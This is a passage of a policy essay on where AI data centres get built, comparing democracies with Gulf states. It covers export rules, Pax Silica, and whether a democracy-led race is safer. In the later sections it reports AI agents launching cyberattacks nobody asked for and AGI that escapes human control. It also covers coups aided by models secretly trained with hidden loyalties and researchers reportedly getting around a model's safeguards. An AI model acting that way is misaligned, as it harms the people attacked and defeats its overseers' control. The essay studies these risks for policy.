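Democracies can also decide that they don't want more clusters. Norway's government announced a licensing scheme for data centres on the day Statnett's pause began. It wants to favour sites that benefit Norwegian society, for example by supporting digital security or giving the country access to AI computing power. As recently as March, the energy ministry had told Argus it had "no plans to move away" from treating all industries equally. Industry groups complained about the speed of the change and about rules that might apply retroactively.

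After this reversal, an American company planning a cluster in Norway could fairly conclude that democracies are unpredictable hosts too. But the reversal was public, and companies and opposition parties could contest it. A developer risks a long delay or a refusal rather than the theft of a model.

Foreign ownership is part of the objection. Foreign companies own about 90% of Norway's data centre capacity, according to Evertiq, and the sector creates few jobs once the sites are built. In France, domestic companies hold 9% of the capacity that data centres have reserved. Viseth describes how Norwegian opponents of wind farms, who have long complained about foreign owners, now fear that data centres will bring more turbines. A voter in Narvik may reasonably ask why local hydropower should run an American company's AI service for customers in Germany.

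Other industries need the same electricity. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reports the Shift Project's warning that data centre reservations are starting to compete with projects to cut industrial emissions, such as replacing a factory's gas burners with electric ones. The Norwegian government expects higher prices to reduce demand from heavy industry, and in March Sweden's grid operator lowered its forecast for every large category of user except data centres. Data centres can usually outbid a smelter because electricity is a small part of their costs. This benefits power sellers but may hurt a town that depends on the smelter.

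American data centres that bypass the grid-connection queue usually do so by burning gas on site. That would be hard to reconcile with climate targets in much of Europe. It is easier in Alberta, and India's grid already runs mostly on coal. Australia has taken a middle course by promising regulatory priority to data centres that pay for renewable energy and share benefits with local communities.

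Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that copyright law may make it difficult to train frontier models in some countries. But privacy and data sovereignty laws require companies to process some information locally, so they must build there even if power is expensive. For example, if French health records must stay in France, a company cannot process them in Abu Dhabi. On the whole, copyright and data laws favour inference in democracies and push training towards the United States.

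### Could they match the Gulf by 2028 or 2030?

The figures below are rough estimates of new AI capacity at large sites. Adding up announcements would overstate capacity, because many projects are speculative and some developers request power for the same project in several places. The 2028 figures mostly count sites that are under construction or already have both power and a customer. The 2030 figures assume that developers finish only a minority of their gigawatt-scale plans on time.

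| New AI capacity in operation | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Sweden and Finland | 0.6–1 GW | 1–2 GW |
| France | 0.3–0.7 GW | 1–2 GW |
| United Kingdom | 0.1–0.3 GW | 0.5–1 GW |
| Canada and Australia | 0.4–0.8 GW | 1.5–3 GW |
| India and Japan | 0.7–1.2 GW | 2–3.5 GW |
| **All of these democracies** | **2.1–4 GW** | **6–11.5 GW** |
| **UAE and Saudi Arabia** | **1.2–1.8 GW** | **3–6 GW** |

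The Gulf's plans are much larger, at 5 GW in Abu Dhabi and some 8 GW for Humain. But the table applies a similar discount to them, so the Gulf's 2028 figure is mainly Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt. The European figures are plausible given the forecast that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, which would be about 5 GW if AI data centres use 100 GW worldwide by then. The European Union's plan for up to five sites with around 100,000 chips each adds little to the 2028 estimate, since nobody had started building any of them by June.

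Together, these democracies will probably add about twice as much capacity as the Gulf. None is likely to have a full gigawatt on one campus by the end of 2028, when Abu Dhabi's should have been running for almost a year. That matters for training but much less for inference, because a company could serve the same customers from five 200 MW sites in different countries. An attack or a political dispute at one site would take only a fifth of that capacity offline.

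Replacing the Gulf would be harder than the comparison makes it look, because developers will want most of this capacity whether or not they also build in Abu Dhabi. To replace the Gulf's 1.2 to 1.8 GW in 2028, the other democracies would have to build roughly half as much again in under two years on the same crowded grids, which they almost certainly could not do. By 2030 they would need another 3 to 6 GW. That is just about conceivable if governments start clearing the grid queues soon, but not otherwise.

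The cheapest way to get data centres running sooner may be to give them earlier grid connections if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centres if these reduced their demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. This might even help north of Svartisen, where Statnett mainly fears periods of little wind and doesn't know how much customers would reduce their consumption. A cluster contractually required to cut its load would remove some of that uncertainty. It could move part of its work to another country for a few hours, although a company already short of chips may have nowhere to move it.

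## Who would belong to the coalition, and how much could be built outside it?

Even if democracies find enough power for new clusters, the United States still has to decide which countries may buy AI chips freely and how many chips the rest may have. The Biden administration, two Washington think tanks and the Trump administration have each answered this differently. Only the Biden administration wrote general numerical limits into law, and the Trump administration dropped them within four months.

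### How did the diffusion rule sort countries?

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced AI could help hostile states and groups with cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. Countries in the first tier could buy as many chips as they liked. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists them: the United States, twelve countries in western and northern Europe, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. The third tier held China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy almost no advanced chips. All other countries, including the Gulf states, were in the second tier and faced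 limits.

The table gives the main limits from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An "advanced GPU" is roughly one H100. The power figures assume 1,300 advanced GPUs per megawatt, the ratio in the first halls in Abu Dhabi.

| Buyers in a second-tier country | Limit in advanced GPUs | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| One small order, with no licence | 1,700 | about 1 MW |
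| All ordinary buyers in the country | 50,000 | about 40 MW |
| The same buyers, if their government signed a security agreement with Washington | 100,000 | about 80 MW |
| An approved local company, over two years | 320,000 | about 250 MW |

Under these limits, an approved Emirati company could have equipped the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi but not the first gigawatt, which will need about two million H100-equivalents.

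American and allied companies that met strict security standards could also place up to 7% of their worldwide AI compute in any one second-tier country. A percentage limit rises as the industry grows, so it doesn't become stricter every year as a fixed cap does. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, or roughly 10 million H100-equivalents today. Seven percent of that is 700,000, about a third of Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt. If Google kept its share and the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, its 7% would cover nearly the whole gigawatt by January 2028, when the site is due to be finished.

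The rule also restricted exports of model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, but exempted American and allied companies unless they sent the weights to an arms-embargoed country. So OpenAI could still have run its best model in Abu Dhabi if it met the security standards.

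Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. That month the Commerce Department told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In late July the published regulations still included the rule's list of first-tier countries. They also had a category for countries that had earned a higher cap by giving Washington assurances, but named none.

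### Why did the rule restrict Poland and Estonia?

The rule put ten members of the European Union in the first tier and 17 in the second. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists Poland and Estonia among the 17, so they had the same status as the UAE.

The White House said that first-tier countries had robust systems for protecting technology, and technology sectors aligned with American interests. It does not seem to have explained publicly which part of this test Poland or Estonia failed. Military alliance was not the deciding factor, because both belong to NATO, while neutral Ireland made the first tier. Smuggling across the Russian border can't be the whole explanation either, because Finland and Norway also border Russia and were in the first tier. One guess is that officials started with the countries they already worked with on chip policy and kept the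 list short.

The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions" in the EU's single market. This was a good practical point, because goods move from Germany to Poland without customs checks and Washington would have struggled to cap chips in one country but not the other.

The cap would not have hurt Poland at first. Government sources quoted in Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies US restricts AI chip exports to Poland* (2025) said the country was using less than 10% of its limit, which means fewer than 5,000 chips. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, warned that in the longer term foreign companies could build fewer data centres in Poland and the country might have to import the most advanced models. CEPA's *Trump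 Should Support European AI Allies* argued that the rule overlooked how closely Poland and the Baltic states were aligned with the United States, and urged Trump to promote them if he kept the rule.

### Where would CNAS and Carnegie draw the line?

CNAS proposed a less restrictive approach in July 2025, two months after Trump's Gulf agreements. Frontier training would stay in the United States and its closest allies, while other partners would get "subfrontier" compute. The United States would keep building data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to stop them from overtaking it in compute. CNAS also wanted Washington to support useful AI applications abroad, so that fewer governments would feel they needed their own frontier clusters.

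Because the frontier moves, a "subfrontier" limit delays the Gulf's growth without capping it. Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt will have more computing power than any data centre operating today, but only about 40% as much as the largest one in 2028. The site would break the limit this year but might satisfy it in two years. The condition that Gulf states must not overtake the United States is weaker still, because even the full 5 GW campus would equal only about a fifth of current American capacity.

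Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies to form a "compute coalition", an informal network whose members would not have to agree on every aspect of AI policy. Members would speed up security reviews of one another's investments in AI infrastructure and might accept one another's safety tests. Countries with strong AI security institutes, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, would research safety and security together.

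The researchers also suggest export rules that favour members. They cite the diffusion rule as one model, but think a version negotiated with allies might last longer than one imposed on them. They would still work with the Gulf states, and write that democracies "do not need a monopoly on AI" but must stay ahead. They do not say how much capacity the Gulf could have before the United States relied on it too much.

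The coalition would have plenty of capital. Norway's sovereign fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and Europe's listed companies are worth about $18 trillion. But Norway's fund must keep nearly all its money in listed shares and bonds, so it could not finance clusters as freely as a Gulf fund can.

The coalition generates far more electricity than China only if it includes India, according to the researchers' calculation. They count India as a democracy, but V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. Many people would dispute that classification, since India's ruling party lost its majority in the 2024 election. But a coalition that followed V-Dem strictly would lose its most populous member and about 1,900 TWh of electricity a year.

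### Who belongs to Pax Silica?

The Trump administration has built its own coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to energy and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and there were 25 by August.

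Pax Silica evidently does not require its members to hold free elections, since Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. Its founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to "trusted technology" and free enterprise. India joined in February, which Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described as another sign that its relations with Washington were recovering.

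On 15 November 2026, ten countries, none of them in the EU, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure together. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

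Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to protect two kinds of assets. The first is technology, including software and know-how, that could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage if stolen or passed on. Model weights would presumably qualify. The second is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The declaration also proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience.

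The UAE has promised on paper to prevent much of what its critics fear. But the declaration relies on each member to enforce its own national policies more strictly, so the UAE government, which those critics suspect, would be responsible for enforcement there.

The table compares eight countries. The ratings are Freedom House's.

| Country | Political rating | Diffusion-rule tier | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
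| United Kingdom | Free | First | Founding member |
| France | Free | First | Only through the EU |
| Poland | Free | Second | Only through the EU |
| Estonia | Free | Second | Observer |
| India | Partly Free | Second | Member |
| UAE | Not Free | Second | Member |
| Qatar | Not Free | Second | Member |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | Second | Not a member |

Every country in the diffusion rule's first tier was a democracy, so an autocracy probably had little chance of getting unlimited chips. But the first tier also excluded some democracies, such as Poland and Estonia.

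Membership in Pax Silica seems to depend mainly on what a country can contribute and whether its government wants to sign. A country's political system hardly matters. Qatar belongs, while France, a democracy and a NATO ally, has not signed in its own right. Alignment with Washington explains membership better, but not fully. Kazakhstan, an autocracy with close ties to Russia and China, joined in June, and it has large mineral reserves that the coalition needs. Kazakhstan and Singapore also belong to China's rival group, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

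Joining also brings little immediate access to chips. Qatar signed in January, but its companies still need US licences. The UAE's most important buyers got their licence exemption through a separate rule in July.

### Could the United States enforce a limit?

A coalition that allowed some clusters outside its members' territory could restrict how many chips a country gets, which models run there, or what the chips are used for.

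The number of chips is the easiest thing to control, because a few American companies design nearly all the advanced ones and the US government can stop a sale before the chips ship. Small orders are the main weakness. Under the diffusion rule, 30 shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could have brought in 51,000 without a licence, more than a country's ordinary cap. A separate limit for each country could also allow too much capacity across a region. If AI data centres use 100 GW worldwide in 2030, a 5% limit would permit all 5 GW planned in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia could add another 5 GW.

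Training compute is a poor measure of capability to base a limit on. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips expected in Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The 50,000 chips allowed under the diffusion rule's ordinary cap could have done so in two months. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations allows more capable models every year.

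Washington could instead test each model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and bar American companies from loading the most dangerous models onto chips abroad. It could also demand records of which models these companies run in the Gulf. Models that G42 trains itself would be much harder to police, because inspectors would have to know what G42 was using the chips for.

Limiting a site to inference is the hardest restriction to enforce. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assume in their financial model that a data centre uses new chips for training at first and later moves them to inference, so the same machines do both. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to separate because it uses chips much as inference does. A model could attempt tasks in Abu Dhabi while its developer used the results to adjust the weights in Texas. The Abu Dhabi site would run only inference but would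 still help train a frontier model.

Inspectors could look for signs of training in a site's data traffic. A site that serves customers sends out a steady stream of answers, while a training run mostly moves data between the site's own chips. But AI agents that work for hours also send little out, so the two could be hard to tell apart. Builders could also omit the fast connections between racks, which would make one huge training run impractical but still allow most inference. That would not prevent reinforcement learning across several sites, and the owner could install the connections later if nobody checked.

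The United States can therefore enforce only one of these limits, a cap on chips, without access to the site or its records. It can enforce a cap only before the chips are delivered, and since July the approved buyers in the UAE have had no cap.

### What would members gain, and why would some decline?

Chips are the most valuable thing Washington could offer members. But most democracies can already buy them freely, so France loses little by staying out of Pax Silica. Export rules that favoured members would give countries a stronger reason to join. If Washington again left some democracies out, though, the rules would also bring back the resentment Poland and Estonia felt in 2025.

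Members would also get faster investment approvals, joint security research and more influence over common rules. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions new opportunities for European businesses. The United States would gain access to its partners' land and electricity. It already depends on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and a coalition would give those countries more reason to cooperate.

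ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that Washington has to offer firmer commitments. For example, the US Defense Department could promise to buy the output of a Canadian or Australian gallium plant for 20 years, and the government could make the immigration system predictable so that Asian chipmakers can bring the staff they need to their American factories.

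Some governments would refuse because membership could cost them business with China. Dutch officials and industry representatives worry that membership will further limit what ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, can sell in China. Other governments want to keep control of their AI laws. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), nearly three dozen countries have signed a separate declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government that wants stricter rules may not want to join a group moving in that direction.

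European countries also have little bargaining power in Pax Silica, partly because they lack a common semiconductor policy, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Some governments doubt that the United States will remain a reliable partner.

Sovereignty has already caused a dispute in the Philippines, which joined in April and plans a large industrial zone for chips and AI. In May, Joshua Bingcang, who heads the government agency developing the site, said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said his remarks had been taken out of context.

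A similar arrangement in Abu Dhabi would address one of the main worries about Gulf clusters, because local police would have no legal right to enter the site or give orders to its staff. But if the Philippines, a US treaty ally, would not accept American law on its soil, Abu Dhabi's absolute monarchy probably wouldn't either.

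## Does a race led by democracies make the world safer?

Every coalition proposed so far rests on the idea that the world is safer if democracies stay ahead in AI. Some critics reject this because they doubt that anyone could control the most powerful systems. Others do not trust the leading democracy with that advantage.

### Why does Tegmark call it a suicide race?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, wrote *The Hopium Wars* in reply to Amodei's entente strategy. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. His argument runs like this:

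1. If democracies race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it or give it the right goals.
4. An AGI that nobody controls would probably take power from every government, including the one whose companies built it.
5. So both sides lose as soon as either one finishes.

Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" because it would have no winner, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

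The argument depends on its third step. Tegmark says what matters is whether a way to control AGI is found before AGI arrives, not when AGI arrives. In 2024 he thought it very unlikely that control would come first. Companies mostly trained language models not to say harmful things, which doesn't necessarily change what the models would do. They also spent far less on control than on making models more capable. He adds that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that people could lose control of AI, and merely predict that this won't happen.

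Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this step. Suppose that losing control of AI counts as a loss of 100, that Chinese domination counts as a loss of 60, and that democracies beat China four times out of five if they race. The table gives the expected loss, ignoring AI's benefits.

| | Chance of losing control if both race | Chance if only China builds AGI | Expected loss if both race | Expected loss if only China builds |
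|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is fairly easy | 10% | 5% | 21 | 62 |
| Control is very hard | 90% | 80% | 91 | 92 |

If AGI is fairly easy to control, racing to build it is much better than leaving it to China, and an agreement for both sides to stop is worth signing only if the chance that China secretly breaks it is below about one in three. If AGI is very hard to control, racing and leaving it to China are almost equally bad. Only an agreement that stops both sides would help much, and it is worth trying even if it will almost certainly fail.

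So Tegmark's argument is a good reason to seek an agreement, but a weaker reason for democracies to stop alone. One reader made much the same point in a comment under the essay. Another thought the main disagreement was about which danger is greater, losing control or permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks dictatorship is much more likely could accept most of Tegmark's reasoning and still want to race.

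The claim that the entente provokes China is only partly convincing. American chip controls gave Beijing a strong reason to build up its own chip industry. But in 2017, five years before the main controls, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it would probably have competed anyway.

Tegmark wants countries to keep developing "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific tasks, and to ban AGI until its developers can give numerical safety guarantees. He compares this to nuclear regulation, which requires the risk of a meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. No AI company can calculate such a figure for its models. Tools have also become harder to distinguish from AGI, because companies now sell agents that do many kinds of work for hours without supervision.

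### Do leaders use their leads to be careful?

Supporters of the entente reply that a lead would give democracies time to make AI safe. The history of the atomic bomb offers limited support for this. The main reason for the Manhattan Project was fear of a German bomb, but by the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but the work went on. The United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years. In 1946 it proposed international control, but it kept building bombs in the meantime, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

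Leaders in a field have paused for safety before. In 1974, the American scientists who led genetic engineering called for a halt to some of their own experiments, and researchers largely observed it until a conference agreed on safety rules the next year. However, unlike those scientists, the companies leading in AI have a military rival to fear and a lot of money at stake.

### What did Amodei propose in late 2026?

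The best current test is Anthropic, which *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes as winning the AI race. In September, its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that were unrelated to their task, on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

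This incident supports Tegmark's third step but does not prove it. The agents did little damage, and Amodei still believes it is possible to build AI safely. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democracies would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a US law to support the plan. The law would require risk assessments, independent tests and resident evaluators at every frontier company. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.

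Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would help restrain China.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures would gain.

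| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The figures are based on the assumption that developers apply the wait to every improved model. Anthropic has also delayed its next large training run by six weeks. The same group estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

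Anthropic has therefore used its lead to be more careful, but only slightly. Competition is part of the reason it hasn't been more careful still. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and nothing yet requires its rivals to wait. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

The larger problem is that the American lead over China is too short. In May, Anthropic estimated the lead to be "at least several months", less than the extra year or two Amodei wants. A legal waiting period alone could use up much of it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Under this plan, if talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

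Several leaders have backed a slower pace. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace AI development. But Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that if one major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain. In September, President Trump was not interested and Beijing called the proposal "fearmongering". Singer thinks China may change its mind if its own models start behaving dangerously. The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

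### Would a slowdown push work to the Gulf?

A slowdown would push work abroad if its rules applied to places instead of companies. Amodei's proposals mostly apply to companies and their models. If Congress made OpenAI wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the company could not avoid the wait by running the model in Abu Dhabi.

A limit on data centres in the United States would have the opposite effect. AGSI reports that local opposition is already leading American companies to look for sites abroad, and *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about US policy could benefit Gulf technology companies. A small burden might be enough to move a project. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper, found that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20% across 85 countries, and concludes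 that regulation, financing and trust can easily outweigh cheap power. American sites could lose business if regulation there became much stricter, but the Gulf would also have to convince customers that their data was safe.

Money may matter more than either. A stock market crash in November wiped out about $3 trillion. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes the crash more to doubts about AI revenue than to fear of regulation. It cites an estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If private investors pull back, total construction may fall, but Gulf governments can keep building with their own money, so their share of the world's compute could rise even without a slowdown law.

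Companies based in the Gulf are a harder problem than American companies operating there. An American law would not normally bind G42 or Humain, and either could offer chips and a salary to researchers who disliked the rules at home. Neither is close to the frontier, but a long slowdown would give them time to catch up. The US government could require them to accept its waiting periods and inspections as a condition of buying chips, for example when G42's licence exemption expires in April.

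Enforcement would also be harder abroad. A ban on using a new model for research works only if someone can check what the model is doing, and even a site that only runs finished models could host thousands of automated researchers. Evaluators would need access to the site's records, and they would also need visas if the site were in Abu Dhabi. Leicht and Singer say the science of verifying such commitments is at an early stage, so it makes sense to start with sites where evaluators can go to court if a company denies them access.

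On the other hand, a slowdown would make it easier for companies to avoid building in the Gulf. A company that waits an extra year for power in Finland or Alberta loses less if its competitors are also waiting. Other democracies would also have time to clear their backlogs of grid connections, if their governments used it.

### Could someone use AI to seize power in a democracy?

Tom Davidson and two co-authors argue in *AI-enabled coups* that someone could. Their report, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take over even an established democracy:

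- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Hidden loyalty.** A company's chief executive could secretly train a model to serve him. That model might pass its loyalty on to the models it helped build, including some that the armed forces later used.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the best models for itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

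No one has carried out such a coup, and the most dangerous versions require more capable AI and far more military robots than exist now. But the argument does show a drawback of the entente strategy. A longer lead gives developers more time for safety work, but it also makes exclusive access more valuable to whoever has it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that several institutions have access to the strongest models and independent experts check them for hidden loyalties.

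Clusters in the Gulf would be a poor check on an American president, although one could argue that they would spread power more widely. American companies will use most of the capacity, an American company supplies the chips, and the sheikh who controls G42 has backed a company that invested in the president's family business. A president who wanted to escape oversight might prefer a site abroad. In 2002, the Bush administration began holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay partly because its lawyers expected American courts to have no jurisdiction there. The Supreme Court did not reject that view until 2004. Clusters in Canada, France and Japan would spread power better because they would be under independent governments and courts.

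### Why do allies fear being cut off?

On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreigner anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, so it shut the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, so some people suspected retaliation. Rasser's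 criticism does not depend on this, because he argues that even a valid security concern needs a fair and predictable process.

The order treated Britain and the UAE alike. CEPA says it came with no warning or transition period and hurt people who used the models to defend against cyberattacks. The EU official responsible for technological sovereignty called it "another wake-up call". *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders, of the Dutch far right, joined calls for Europe to control its own AI. Officials and other prominent figures in several allied countries described access to frontier models as "critical infrastructure" (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*).

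Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the embargo to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time. The Obama administration later added safeguards, but distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. About 46 countries are now putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own.

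Hosting a cluster would not have protected an ally from the June order. If Anthropic had been running Fable 5 in Narvik, Norwegians would have lost access too, because the order restricted access by nationality. But the chips would still have been in Norway and could have run a European or open-weight model. So allies that fear another cutoff have good reason to want both clusters and models of their own.

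This distrust weakens the coalition. The entente strategy offers governments a share of AI's benefits in return for political support, but they will give less support if Washington can withdraw those benefits suddenly. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that foreign governments may decide not to build their future on American AI, and Gulf rulers can draw the same conclusion.

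### Do elections and courts still constrain American leaders?

A race led by democracies makes the world safer to some extent, because legislators and courts can check the government. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January (Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*), so critics of the Gulf deals will be able to investigate them, which no Emirati legislator can do. Eleven days after the June order, an Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Whether it did is unsettled, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software itself.

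But the models came back because the administration changed its mind. Even a fast court case takes weeks, and Americans will not elect another president until November 2028. By then, AI may have advanced a great deal. Elections also work best on problems voters notice, such as a data centre next door or a higher electricity bill, and nobody would notice a hidden loyalty in a military model without an expert audit.

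Rasser suggests a permanent agency that would review the security of frontier models, with protections against capture by industry or politicians. The agency would help more against an arbitrary order than against a president determined to ignore the law. Even so, an American president who abuses AI has to overcome judges, state governments and a hostile Congress, while a Gulf monarch faces no comparable opposition.

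### Which objections apply to clusters in the Gulf?

Tegmark's argument counts against the whole coalition, because if nobody can control AGI, it makes little difference whether the first one runs in a democracy. But the argument also removes the main strategic reason for building in the Gulf, that the extra compute helps America stay ahead. Tegmark expects the United States and China, once both have adopted safety standards, to pressure other countries so that companies cannot escape those standards by moving. The two countries would then have to watch a large cluster in Abu Dhabi, among other places.

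The danger of a coup in the leading democracy is a reason not to give the United States, or any single company, an overwhelming lead. It would be a reason to build clusters in the Gulf only if American institutions became so weak that a president was no more constrained than a monarch, and even then Canada or France would be a better choice.

Allies' fear of losing access to American models is an argument against a coalition that Washington can run by decree. An Emirati host would still be just as able to steal a model or pressure a tenant, but the fear makes it harder to organise hosting in allied countries instead, since a government that doubts American promises may hesitate to give scarce electricity to American companies. Washington could reduce that doubt by guaranteeing that countries hosting a cluster keep access to the models running on it, at least for a fixed notice period.
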